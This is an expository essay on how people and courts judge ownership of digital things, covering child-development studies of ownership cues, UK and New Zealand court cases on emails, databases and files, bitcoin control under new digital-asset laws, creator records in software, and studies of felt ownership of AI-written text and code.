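# Ownership of digital things: do possession, creation and control still show who owns files, accounts, data and ideas?

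## How people judge who owns a physical thing, and what digital goods change

Ownership is a relationship between an agent, usually a person or an organisation, and that agent's property. People judge who owns a physical thing partly by who made it, who has it and who controls its use. With a home-made chair, this is often one person, who built it, keeps it at home and decides who sits in it. Digital things such as files, accounts, downloaded purchases and personal records are harder to judge because making, holding and controlling them may involve different people or organisations. For example, one person may write a spreadsheet, a colleague may upload it to a shared folder, another colleague may have a link that lets him edit it as he likes, and a cloud company may store it on its servers.

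### Ownership, possession, access and authorization

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an owner as someone with rights over a thing that others do not share. Theorists often list the rights to use the thing, to exclude others from it, and to give or sell it. Some hold that the right to exclude is the core of ownership, others that ownership comes down to exclusive authority over how a thing is used, and "bundle of rights" theorists hold that no particular right is essential. This disagreement matters more in practice for a file than for a chair, because secretly copying a file overrides the owner's power to exclude without affecting the owner's use of it.

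Possession means having a thing in hand or in one's keeping. Access is the technical ability to open, change or delete a resource, and authorization is permission for a particular action from someone entitled to give it. A person can have any of these without owning the thing. A parking attendant possesses a customer's car. A burglar with a copied key has access to a house but no authorization to enter it, while a guest may be authorized to use the kitchen and nothing more. The colleague with the editing link has access to the spreadsheet, but whether he may delete half of its rows depends on what somebody entitled to decide has told him.

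People also confuse three senses of ownership. Ownership attribution is a judgment, usually by a third party, about who owns something. Psychological ownership is a person's feeling that something is "mine". Legal ownership consists of the rights over a thing that a legal system recognises and enforces. The encyclopedia gives the example of a reader who always sits at the same library table and comes to feel that it is her spot. Nobody would back her if she told a stranger to move. Morewedge and Weiss (2023), in *Psychological ownership*, point out that people may judge ownership differently for themselves and for others, which leaves open whose perception should prevail when the two conflict. With the spreadsheet, an onlooker might say the writer owns it, the editor might feel after months of corrections that it is his, and an employment contract might give it to the firm that employs them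 both.

### The cues for physical objects

Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) observe that no visible feature of an object ties it to a particular owner. Physical possession is a plausible clue, but it often misleads. People therefore infer who owns a thing from a range of observable facts, or cues. Much of what psychologists know about these cues comes from studies of preschool children, who have met few of the formal rules that adults live under.

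One cue to ownership is first possession, the rule of thumb that whoever held or found a thing first owns it. In *Determining who owns what*, Friedman and Neary (2008) told children stories about two characters who take turns with the same toy, and asked whose toy it was. Three- and four-year-olds chose the first player. Two-year-olds did too, but only when the toy lay between the characters at the time of the question. A further experiment ruled out that children were just naming the character they had first associated with the toy. Three- and four-year-olds had difficulty dropping the rule even after hearing evidence that the first holder was not the owner, though in a final experiment they managed to do so in some situations.

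A later paper by Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues, *First possession, history, and young children’s ownership judgments*, suggests that children judge ownership by reasoning about an object's history. They treat the earliest known holder as the best evidence they have about that history, not as the owner by definition. Property law ranks possessors in a comparable way. According to Friedman and Neary's *First Possession Beyond the Law*, the first possessor has more right to an object than anyone else, and earlier possessors have more right than later ones.

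If the rule were applied strictly, every birthday present would still belong to the giver. Blake and Harris (2009), in *Children’s understanding of ownership transfers*, tested when children stop applying it this way. They used dolls to act out two stories for 179 children aged two to five, nearly all visitors to a science museum. In one story, Jill finds a toy horse in her bedroom, wraps it and gives it to Sarah at Sarah's birthday party. In the other, Billy brings a toy bus to the park, and another boy takes it while Billy is getting a drink of water. After each story, the experimenter asked whose toy it was now, who could take it home, and whether the child holding it had to give it back. A child who understands transfer will say that Sarah can keep the horse and that the boy who took the bus must return it.

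Blake and Harris counted a child as competent if they got at least five of six answers right. By that standard, 19% of two-year-olds, 37% of three-year-olds, 42% of four-year-olds and 73% of five-year-olds were competent. Half of the two-year-olds sided with the first possessor in both stories, compared with 8% of the five-year-olds. Part of the difficulty may be that giving the horse away doesn't visibly change it, so the child has to revise a fact about it that no one can see.

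In a second experiment, which used adult dolls and tested 96 children, a third of the four-year-olds (about nine children) favoured whoever held the object last, even when that meant letting an adult thief keep a stolen lamp or bucket. Blake and Harris warn that the stories in the two experiments also differed in other ways. In their pilot work, when the stories took place in a school, some children assumed that the toy belonged to the school. They inferred an owner from the setting alone, as people might for a file in a company's shared folder.

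Working on an object can also change who people think owns it. In Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood's *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer* (2010), an experimenter and a participant each received a set of modelling-clay objects and borrowed from one another. The borrower held the piece, made a small change to it, or moulded it into something new. Participants were more likely to say that the clay belonged to the borrower after creative work than after holding or a small change. How long the borrower handled the clay made no difference. The effect appeared in both adults and preschoolers but was significantly stronger in preschoolers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property*, adults were much more likely to give priority to the original owner.

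The participants in the clay study had a stake in the answers, since half of the disputed clay had been theirs. A follow-up, *Not by labor alone*, had onlookers judge between the owner of some materials and an artist who had turned them into artwork. They gave the work to the artist more readily when the materials were cheap. People therefore seem to weigh the artist's labour against what the owner of the materials stands to lose. Someone who reworks a copy of a file uses up no materials and leaves the original intact, so there may be no loss to weigh against the labour.

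The remaining cue is control of permission, the power to allow or forbid others to use a thing. Owners normally have this power, so it is reasonable to guess that whoever exercises it is the owner. In 2009 Neary, Friedman and Burnstein showed preschoolers one character granting or refusing another the use of an object. Four- and five-year-olds picked the character who controlled permission as the owner, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, older three-year-olds chose the character who stopped the other by refusing permission, but showed no such preference when the character stopped the other in a different way. So even at that age, children can distinguish the right to refuse permission from the ability to prevent use. A password or a sharing setting blurs this distinction, because it blocks people in the same way whether or not the person who set it had the right to.

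Some of these cues count for more than others. In their 2013 review, *Young Children’s Understanding of Ownership*, Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman report that three- and four-year-olds go by what someone tells them about who owns a thing, even when possession suggests otherwise. Adults are also sensitive to how the last user left a thing. In *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, Blazsek and Heintz (2025) had 307 adults read one of three short scenarios. In one, Hans takes a newspaper that another train passenger has been reading. Some readers learned that the passenger had got off and left the paper on his seat, others that he had got up and left all his belongings behind, including the newspaper.

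When the item looked abandoned or free to take, 70% of people across the three scenarios named the taker as the new owner, and 16% thought the taking was wrong. When it did not, 38% named the taker as the new owner and 70% thought the taking was wrong. Those last two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people must have given both answers in one or more scenarios. Perhaps they believed that a wrongful taking can transfer ownership, or perhaps they read "owns now" as "has now". Blazsek and Heintz conclude that people judge ownership partly by inferring intentions, and that ownership is fundamentally a relation between people about resources.

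In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024) found that American adults overestimated how far others shared their view of who owned a thing. The disagreements seemed to come from at least two intuitive theories, one centred on intentions and one that gives priority to physical possession. Anyone who wants to check a machine's attributions of ownership against "what people think" therefore has more than one human standard to choose from, even for physical things.

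### A naive theory or a learned convention

Psychologists disagree about why these cues carry weight. In 2019 Nancekivell, Friedman and Gelman argued that people have a naive theory of ownership, an everyday framework of principles and causes that experience extends and revises. People also have a naive theory of other minds. Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues, in *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions* (2025), summarise the idea as holding that ownership creates an unobservable connection between owner and object, which people use to identify property and to anticipate how others will feel and act towards it. As support, they cite the finding that children understand that a person can own something she dislikes, so children seem to distinguish owning something from wanting it.

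The rival view is that ownership is a social convention. Cultures create norms about objects and pass them down, and children learn them as they learn other norms. On this view, distant societies have similar rules because they found similar solutions to the problem of who controls valuable resources. Smith-Flores and colleagues mention one supporting finding, that children in different cultures behave differently towards other people's property when the owner is away.

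The evidence so far does not settle the matter. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* reports one observation in favour of the naive theory, which is that children tend to say their parents own them. Adults in the same research mostly denied it, and parents who watched were surprised and often insisted they had not taught this. The proposed explanation is that children think a being who makes its own choices cannot be property, and notice that they are not allowed many choices. Direct teaching is therefore an unlikely source of the belief. Children could still have learned it indirectly, since a child who knows that families own their pets could extend that rule to herself.

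Children are also unlikely to learn the first-possession rule from their parents' rulings. Blake and Harris cite observations of families with a two-year-old and a four-year-old, in which parents sided with the child who had a toy first about as often as with the child who was holding it. A child who copied those rulings would have no bias toward the first possessor. Blake and Harris suggest that the bias may be a safe default for a child who gets inconsistent answers, which is not quite a theory of ownership or a convention.

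Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, rejects both accounts. He calls the social-norms account ad hoc and objects that the mental-theory account assumes the notions of possession and ownership that need explaining. He traces ownership intuitions to two systems that also have other uses, one for competing over resources, which many species have, and one for cooperation that benefits both sides. Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023), in *Ownership as an extension of self*, reply that these intuitions more likely come from people treating their belongings as part of themselves.

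Smith-Flores and colleagues tested another proposal, that people see an owner as the one person to whom the rewards of an object, and the harm of losing it, belong. They asked 72 children aged three to eight and 72 adults how good or bad it was for someone to act on another's property without permission. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), children gave an average of 2.2 to looking at or thinking about the object, 3.2 to touching it or drawing on it, and 3.6 to taking it home or eating it. The ratings rise with the owner's loss. They also rise with the degree of physical contact, at least at the lower end, so the experiment does not quite show which of the two children were tracking. Copying a file leaves the owner's access intact and involves no contact with any object.

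The two main accounts of ownership lead to different predictions about how people will judge a new kind of good. If people have a general theory of ownership, they should apply familiar cues immediately and without instruction, and treat whoever first had the good, made it or controls permission to use it as the owner. Their mistakes should also be similar across communities. If ownership rules are conventions, judgments should stay unsettled until a group sets a rule, then differ between groups with different rules and change as people learn the terms of a particular service. There is some evidence of the first pattern for non-physical things, since children from about six use first possession and control of permission to decide who owns an idea. Boyer's model and the cost-based proposal suggest more narrowly that intuitions about ownership will be weaker when taking something leaves nobody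 with less.

A machine that learns about ownership from examples has to learn two links: one from cues to an owner, and one from the owner to what others may or may not do with the thing. Nancekivell and colleagues describe two ways a child could learn the first link. She might pick up a regularity (most dolls she has seen belong to girls, so this doll does), or she might grasp a principle (owners decide who uses their things, so the person deciding is probably the owner). Both give the right answer when the new case resembles the examples. The regularity fails for a boy who received a doll as a present, while the principle at least gives a reason to ask how he got it. A machine trained mostly on coats, cars and toys can do well on more coats, cars and toys with either kind of link, so a high score on those is little evidence of how it will handle a folder of files.

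### What a digital good changes

The plainest difference is that a digital good can be copied without its owner losing it. Economists call a good rival when one person's use or taking makes it unavailable to others, and non-rival when it does not. The toys and the clay in the experiments were rival goods, and the questions depended on that. "Who can take the toy home?" has a single answer because there is one horse. Had Jill emailed Sarah a drawing of a horse, both girls could have kept it. Someone whose file has been copied still has the file, unlike the victim of the theft, whose toy is gone. First possession is also harder to establish, because an onlooker cannot tell which of two identical copies came first without provenance, a recorded history of who created, changed and transferred the thing. Some digital goods are still rival. Only one person can hold a given username on a service,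 and a thief who changes the password to an account shuts the owner out of it. An owner also loses a file if someone deletes the only copy.

Having access to something through a link or login doesn't necessarily keep others from having it too. Only one child can hold a toy bus at a time, but ten people can use the same link to a spreadsheet at once, and any of them may be able to forward it. Someone who sees a person editing the file can tell that the person has access, but can tell little about whether anyone entitled to give permission did so.

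Custody means keeping a thing on someone else's behalf. Cloakrooms and garages keep physical goods for short periods and issue a ticket that shows whose coat or car it is. A platform keeps digital goods for years, and it also runs the controls through which its users allow or forbid access. Its terms may give the buyer of a film or a book only a licence, which is permission to use it on stated conditions without owning it. Possession and control of permission can then both point to the company, while creation or payment points to the user. The company that stores the spreadsheet holds it on behalf of the writer, the uploader and the editor, but it could lock all three out at once, a power none of them has.

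## Possession: holding a copy, a file or a key

Possession is good evidence of who owns a physical object, for three reasons. Only one person at a time can hold an umbrella. Most people who carry one got it rightfully, usually by buying it. And anyone in the street can see who has it, so the real owner, or a friend who recognised it, could object.

Files most clearly fail the condition that there be a single holder, since a website keeps the report a visitor downloads and a sender keeps the contract she emails. Cloning a code repository (a project folder that also records every change to its files) normally copies the whole history as well as the files, so the clone's contents may look no different from the original's. A leaked dataset can have thousands of holders, including the organisation that lost control of it.

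Most people with downloads, attachments and clones got them rightfully. This is weaker evidence of ownership than it is with umbrellas, because people usually get a file to use rather than to keep as their own. Someone may be sent a contract only to sign it. An open-source licence lets anyone clone and use the code without making them its owner.

Most people who hold a copy of leaked data have no right to it. In March 2014 the British supermarket chain Morrisons learned that data about its employees was on a website, where outsiders might use it to get into the employees' bank accounts. According to the Court of Appeal's *WM Morrison Supermarkets Plc v Various Claimants* (2018), the company got the site taken down within hours, and the man responsible was later sentenced to eight years in prison. Anyone who had downloaded the data before the site came down could still have a copy, but had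 not become the data's owner.

It is also hard to tell who holds a file. A dataset on a laptop is less visible to others than a strange car in a neighbour's drive. The sender of an attachment knows whom she sent it to, but usually not who forwarded it or to whom. Someone can therefore keep a file for years without anyone objecting, and the lack of objections is little evidence that he owns it.

### How much a copy is worth as evidence

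The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the owner is to hold the thing than somebody else is. All the figures in this example are invented. One of six colleagues owns a camera, and one of the six always has it. The owner has it 90% of the time and each of the other five has it 2% of the time, which adds up to 100%. An onlooker who knows only this gives each colleague one chance in six, or odds of 1 to 5. He then sees Maya with the camera. He was 45 times as likely to see this if she owns it as if she doesn't (90% divided by 2%), so he multiplies the old odds by 45:

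1/5 × 0.90/0.02 = 45/5 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1 that the camera is Maya's, a probability of 90%.

Suppose instead that one of the six owns a spreadsheet and has emailed it to the whole team. The owner has a copy 98% of the time and each colleague has one 95% of the time. Finding a copy on Maya's laptop now favours her by only 98 to 95, or about 1.03 to 1, and raises the probability that she owns the spreadsheet from 16.7% to 17.1%. The six percentages add up to 573, whereas with the camera they could not add up to more than 100, so a high figure for the owner meant low figures for everyone else.

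Having a copy can even be evidence against ownership. If the spreadsheet's owner works in a browser and has a downloaded copy only 30% of the time, while colleagues who travel have one 60% of the time, finding a copy on Maya's laptop halves the odds that she is the owner. But a file that almost nobody has, such as a diary its writer has never shown anyone, might give a ratio as high as the camera's. The onlooker needs to know how far a file has spread to judge how strongly a copy indicates ownership, and he usually can't learn that from the copy itself.

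### Emails, a database and video files in court

Courts have faced the same problem when one side had a file that the other wanted. Fairstar Heavy Transport, a shipping company, ended the services of its chief executive, Philip Adkins, after a competitor took it over. Other companies had emailed Adkins at his Fairstar address, and Fairstar's server had automatically forwarded the emails to his personal address and then deleted them. According to SCL's *E-mails* (2014), a commentary from a British society for computer law, Fairstar kept no copies and needed to see the emails to find out whether certain transactions bound it.

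In 2012 the High Court ruled only on whether Fairstar had a proprietary right, meaning one enforceable against everyone, in the content of the emails. Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart considered whether the sender of an email owns its content, whether the recipient does, and whether either might own it and license it to the other. York University's *Owning an email* sets out a further option, that sender and recipient share the title with everyone to whom the message is later forwarded.

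He rejected all of these. According to Pinsent Masons' *Content of emails should generally not be considered as property*, he asked whether shared ownership would allow a supplier whose server had crashed to demand access to his customers' servers and rebuild his archive from their copies. He thought the consequences would be considerable and probably bad if it did, and he had difficulty seeing what use the shared right would be if it did not.

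The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in 2013 without deciding who owned the emails. Lord Justice Mummery called the reference to a proprietary right "a distraction", in a passage quoted by the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2013). Adkins had been Fairstar's agent, and an agent must let his principal inspect and copy documents about the principal's affairs, even after the relationship has ended. SCL points out that this duty applied whoever owned the documents. Of the two parties, only Adkins had copies of the emails, so he could keep them from Fairstar as fully as if they were paper letters, but he was still required to let Fairstar see them.

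In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal considered whether a company can withhold a customer's data until the customer pays, as a mechanic can keep a repaired car under a possessory lien. Your Response managed a database of subscribers for a magazine publisher, Datateam, and refused to give it access when the two disagreed over fees. According to Pinsent Masons' *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed*, Your Response argued that a person possesses a thing if he has physical control of it and both intends and is able to exclude others. The judges held that people can control electronic information but cannot possess it, and that Your Response had broken its contract by refusing to supply a copy.

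Lord Justice Floyd's reason was that the law treats storage media and rights such as copyright as property, but has never treated information itself that way. Lord Justice Davis was concerned about consequences, such as a lien on data giving one creditor an advantage over the others when a company fails. His concern is a reason for courts to leave the change to Parliament, but it doesn't show that controlling a database differs in principle from possessing a car.

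New Zealand's highest court has been more willing to treat files as things. Jonathan Dixon, whose case reached it in 2015, worked for a firm that provided security for a bar in Queenstown. During the 2011 Rugby World Cup, the bar's cameras filmed an England player there with a woman. Dixon asked a receptionist to compile that footage on a desktop computer, then moved the files to his USB stick, deleted them from the desktop and tried to sell them to media companies abroad. The bar's manager refused him permission to sell them, and he later posted the footage on YouTube.

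In *Jonathan Dixon v R* (2015), the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that digital files were property for the purposes of the offence of accessing a computer system and dishonestly obtaining property. It reasoned that people could identify the files, value them and transfer them, and that the files altered the physical state of whatever stored them. The decision restored Dixon's original conviction by a jury. The Court of Appeal had thought "property" was the wrong word, because a file is just a stored sequence of bytes, no different from pure information. Dixon had copied the files and deleted the originals, but he would still have obtained property if he had left the originals in place.

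Harvey, in *Digital Property*, criticises the decision, arguing that the court misunderstood what a digital file is and relied on false assumptions about technology. The argument from physical presence looks weak, because any recorded information alters the state of whatever it is recorded on, and the court declined to reconsider the orthodox view that information is not property.

Having the footage on his own USB stick did not strengthen Dixon's claim to it. The jury had to decide whether he believed he had authority to take it. The bar's manager testified that Dixon could use its computers only for security and liquor licensing, apart from some work on its website. A court can therefore treat a file as property without treating the person who has a copy as its owner.

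### What a private key does

All these disputes were about files that anyone with access could copy. One reply is that possession still works as a cue to ownership for digital things that only one person can use at a time, if exclusive control replaces physical holding. The usual example is bitcoin, which a holder controls with a long secret number called a private key.

Bitcoins are recorded in a public ledger, called a blockchain, rather than in a separate file for each coin. Many computers keep copies of the ledger. Each unspent entry consists of an amount and a condition for spending it, normally a signature from a particular key. Suppose an entry for one bitcoin requires Ana's key and she wants to pay Ben. Her software writes a message that identifies the entry and gives Ben's address, then signs the message with her key. Other computers check the signature against the matching public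 key, which confirms that the signer had the private key without revealing it. They also check that nobody has already spent the entry. Once the message is in the ledger, Ana's entry is spent and replaced by one that only Ben's key can spend. Ana still has her key, but she can no longer use it to spend that coin.

Ana's key therefore lets her spend the coin and, as long as she keeps the key secret, prevents everyone else from spending it. It doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying the ledger. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) similarly describes the benefit of a bitcoin as the power to put an unspent entry into a message that the network will record. That power stays exclusive only if a transfer takes it away from the person making the transfer, as handing over an umbrella does and emailing a spreadsheet does not.

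Control of a coin could therefore be about as good a sign of ownership as holding the camera was in the example, because owners would be much more likely than anyone else to have it. The key weakens this evidence because it is only a number, which anyone who sees it can copy as easily as a file. Nobody can reset the key to a bitcoin the way a company can reset a customer's password.

### How the law defines control

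Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* explains that English law traditionally divided personal property into "things in possession", such as cars and gold bars, and "things in action", which are rights that people can enforce but not touch, such as debts. A bitcoin is hard to put in either group, because nobody can pick it up and nobody owes it to its holder.

Section 1 of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, its single operative sentence, provides that a thing can be "the object of personal property rights" even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. This expressly includes things that are "digital or electronic in nature". The Act came into force on 2 December 2025 and extends to England and Wales and Northern Ireland. It does not list the digital things that count as property, define control, or set a rule for who owns a particular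 asset, and leaves those questions to the courts. It also does not provide that a database can be possessed, so Your Response would still have to persuade a court of that before it could claim a lien.

American legislation defines control much more fully. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model set of commercial laws that states enact separately, often with changes. In 2022 its drafters added Article 12, on "controllable electronic records", which include some virtual currencies and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique ledger entries that often refer to an image. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). More than 30 other jurisdictions have adopted the 2022 amendments in some form, according to Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026).

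New York's current test for control is in section 12-105, published in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026). A person has control if the record, or the system that contains it, gives her the power to enjoy "substantially all the benefit" of the record, the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so, and the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else. She must also be able to identify herself readily as having these powers, but she can do this with a cryptographic key instead of her name.

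A power can be "exclusive" here even if two people share it, unless the arrangement is lopsided. For example, if a customer can move a coin only when a company also signs, but the company can move it alone, the customer's power is not exclusive. Once a person has shown that she has the powers to exclude others and to transfer, a court presumes that those powers are exclusive.

### A stolen key and a key at an exchange

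Suppose a thief photographs the paper on which Ana wrote her key. Either of them can now spend the coin. Neither needs the other's signature, so the exception for lopsided arrangements doesn't apply, and both seem to have control under the wording of section 12-105. The thief then moves the coin to his own address, so that only he can spend it. The ledger will show a valid signature from Ana's key, just as if she had sold the coin.

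Under Article 12, Ana still has a claim against the thief even though he has control, but the article also protects people who buy from him. Skadden's *Amendments to Uniform Commercial Code Aim to Provide Clarity on the Transfer* (2022) explains that a good-faith purchaser who obtains control without notice of anyone else's property right takes the asset free of competing claims. The victim of an NFT theft could therefore lose her claim to the NFT once an honest buyer has it. The rule does not protect the thief, because he is not a good-faith purchaser. The ledger looks the same whether the thief or the honest buyer has control, although only the buyer owns the NFT.

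Many people never hold a key and instead leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades digital assets and often stores them for its customers. Under section 12-105, a customer has control of a coin through the exchange if the exchange has control of it and acknowledges that it does so on her behalf. Both then have control of the same coin. The exchange does not have to make this acknowledgement, and making it creates no duty to the customer unless the exchange agrees to one or another law imposes one.

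Who owns the coin becomes an urgent question if the exchange fails. Shakespeare Martineau's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 explained* lists property status as important for trusts and for paying creditors in insolvency, among other matters. The key is on the exchange's computers whether or not the customers own the coins. If the exchange held the coins on trust, they belong to the customers, and the exchange's creditors generally cannot take them. If the customers have only a contractual right to receive coins or money, they have to wait for payment with the other creditors.

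Control of the key also doesn't show which of an exchange's customers owns a coin. The exchange would control the key whichever customer owned the coin, so the likelihood ratio between any two customers is exactly 1, and the key is even less informative than a copy of the team's spreadsheet. To find the owner, an onlooker would need the exchange's account records and its terms of service.

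## Creation: who made the file, the code or the text

A thousand people can have a copy of a report, but copying it doesn't change who wrote it. Creation therefore looks like a better cue to ownership than possession for things that are easily copied. But "she made it" can mean at least four things: she had the idea, did the work, issued the command that created the file, or paid for or directed the work. With digital things, different people often fill these roles.

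Suppose Priya suggests that a software company write a guide for new customers. Tom writes it over two weeks and emails the text to Lena, who pastes it into a new document in the company's shared drive. The company pays Tom, and his manager decides what the guide should cover. If a newcomer asks who created the document, "Priya", "Tom", "Lena" and "the company" could all be true answers, but the shared drive will probably show only Lena's name.

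The same thing happens with a cloud server, a computer that a company rents from a provider over the internet. Omar points out that his team needs a separate server for testing. Grace writes a configuration file that specifies the server's size, location and software. When she saves the file, an automated pipeline, a program that runs fixed steps whenever someone changes the code, sends the provider a command to start the server. Omar had the idea, Grace did the work and the research department pays the bill, but no person issued the command.

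### What creator records show

Most records of creation show who issued the command, or whose account was used. When someone starts a new document, a word processor usually fills in the "author" field with the name in the program's settings. If Lena had started from a template that a former colleague made, the field might still contain the colleague's name.

Copying adds to the confusion. If Ravi copies the guide into his own folder on a shared Linux computer, the author field inside the document still contains Lena's name, because the copy is identical to the original. But the operating system keeps a separate record for each file, and it normally lists Ravi as the owner of the copy, which means little more than that his account ran the copy command. The two records name different people, neither of whom wrote the guide.

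Programmers keep better records. Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores a project's history as a series of changes called commits. Each commit separately records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. By default, Git takes both names from the settings on the contributor's computer without checking them. Git can also show who last changed each line of a file. If Ravi reformats a 900-line file, his name may appear beside every line even though he wrote none of them.

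A cloud provider's log typically contains the time of each command, what it did and which account sent it. For the test server, that account belongs to the pipeline and might be called something like "deploy-bot". The entry is accurate, but it doesn't name Grace, so finding her means tracing the pipeline back to the person who started it.

Tom's employment contract matters more to the legal question than anything in these records, and none of them contain it. Under American copyright law, what an employee writes as part of the job is a "work made for hire", and the employer counts as its author. In the United Kingdom the employee is still the author, but the employer is the first owner of the copyright unless they have agreed otherwise. The company owns the copyright in Tom's guide under both systems. A freelancer who wrote the same guide for the same money would normally keep the copyright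 unless she signed it over, even if the creator field in her file were identical to the one in Tom's.

### Code ownership as a share of changes

Software researchers have tried to measure ownership from such records. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. They gave each binary, a compiled file that the computer runs, an ownership score equal to the share of changes made by its most active contributor. If one developer made 120 of the 200 changes to a binary, its score is 60%.

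Wilson's (2011) review reproduces the correlations between these measures and software failures. In Vista, the ownership score correlated at −0.49 with failures both before and after release, so binaries with one dominant contributor tended to fail less. The number of minor contributors, developers who each made a small share of the changes, correlated at 0.86 with failures before release, more strongly than code size did (0.75). In Windows 7, the ownership score correlated more weakly with failures, at −0.29 before release and a negligible −0.02 afterwards, when many binaries had no reported failures yet. In both versions, binaries with more minor contributors had more failures even after Bird and colleagues controlled for other known influences on quality.

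Studies of other software have had mixed results. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) found the relationship in Vista, the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse, but its strength varied between them. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a replication study from Microsoft, reports that when Foucault and colleagues tested open-source software, their results cast doubt on the general idea that ownership affects quality. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) object that these measures count only the changes people write, and not other work such as reviewing a colleague's changes.

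The score measures responsibility, not property, even if it predicts failures well. The paper's introduction, which Bacchelli reproduces in *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, describes ownership as whether one person has responsibility for a component, and notes that managers can change it deliberately. A manager at Microsoft could raise a binary's score by giving its next hundred changes to one developer, but Microsoft would still own the code. The developer could not sell it or take it to her next job. She would still be a good person to ask about the code, because she probably knows it best and may know who can decide what happens to it.

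### Objects that children make with a friend

A share of changes also doesn't show who worked with whom, which seems to matter to children. Price, DeJesus and Nancekivell (2024), in *She made it with her friend*, questioned 160 North American children aged five to ten about objects with different pasts. The *Digital Literacy* page of their laboratory, Young Minds Research, gives the example of something a child builds in the video game Minecraft, either with a friend or alone. When the children had to choose between objects, they tended to pick those with a social history as more special, whether the objects were digital or physical. In a second study, children rated digital objects with a happy social history higher on a ten-point scale than those with an unhappy one.

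A digital object's past can therefore affect how much a child values it, even though a copy without that past could look the same. But finding a thing special is different from thinking that one owns it. A girl may treasure her grandmother's ring while knowing that it belongs to her grandmother. When two friends build a Minecraft house together, the house may be more special to both of them, but which of them owns it is harder to say.

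It is less clear that friendship itself makes the difference. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, British and Indian children built model monsters and valued them about equally whether or not they worked with a friend. The findings are compatible if children care about having made something with another child, regardless of how close they were. The studies also concerned different things, since the monsters were physical objects that the children had just built.

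### Text and code that a machine wrote

A person who asks a language model for a postcard has the idea and gives the instruction, but the model writes the sentences. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) tested whom people regard as the owner and author of such a text. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and published them on a website. They wrote one postcard alone, edited up to 30 words of one written by the language model GPT-3, chose one from three AI-written versions, and simply received the fourth. They then marked whom each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI".

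On the ownership scale, participants placed all three kinds of AI-written postcard closer to the AI than they placed the postcard they had written themselves. Editing or choosing the text made no significant difference compared with just receiving it. Yet for each kind of AI-written postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI when they filled in the author's name on the website. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". The scale is an imperfect measure of psychological ownership, because a person can think a text ought to belong to her without feeling that it is hers.

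In a second experiment, 96 people each received two postcards written by GPT-3, but were told that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time the participants picked authors from a list, and 71 of them credited the AI while 79 credited the human. They also claimed slightly more ownership when they thought the writer was an AI. At most 23% had credited the AI in the first experiment, compared with 74% in the second. The list probably explains much of that rise, though the experiments differed in other ways too. A name in an author field is therefore weak evidence of who the person filling it in believes wrote the text.

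Later studies looked at people who do more of the writing themselves. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. The editor suggested one sentence at a time, and only on request. On a 7-point scale, participants felt about 1 point less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and about 0.85 points less of the cover letter. But nobody wrote an email with AI or a cover letter without it, so the kind of document may account for part of the drop.

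Zhang and colleagues' other comparison is easier to interpret. Half of the participants received suggestions based on a sample of their own writing, and they felt more ownership than the other half, by about 0.43 points. Draxler and colleagues found no such benefit from fine-tuning GPT-3 on a participant's writing, but they had only 30 participants, who had little or nothing to write themselves for most of the AI-written postcards.

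The effort put into the instruction also matters. Joshi and Vogel's *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written story when they had written a longer prompt for it. For *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tiresome to submit. Users who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to 60 seconds or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times (203 times for a 15-word prompt).

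Among 29 participants, median felt ownership on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 28 with an ordinary button to 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. Median prompt length rose from 15 words with the ordinary button to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Ownership was only weakly correlated with prompt length (0.28) and more strongly with mental demand (0.50). One participant said that moving the slider "felt like work" and made them feel slightly more connected to the story. This is odd, because the slider movements contributed nothing to the story, and in the clay experiment handling a piece for longer did not strengthen the borrower's claim. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice could also have contributed to the increases.

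In a second experiment with 30 new participants, the program also suggested details to add. The median prompt grew to more than 150 words with both the delay and the slider, but participants did not feel significantly more ownership than those in the first experiment. Perhaps the extra words added less to their sense of ownership because the ideas in them came partly from the program.

Programmers feel a similar drop in ownership when they use AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT regarded an average of 44.6% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8% among those who worked without AI. Two of the 29 people in the ChatGPT group claimed sole authorship, compared with half of the 26 people in the other group. Eleven people in the ChatGPT group listed ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author.

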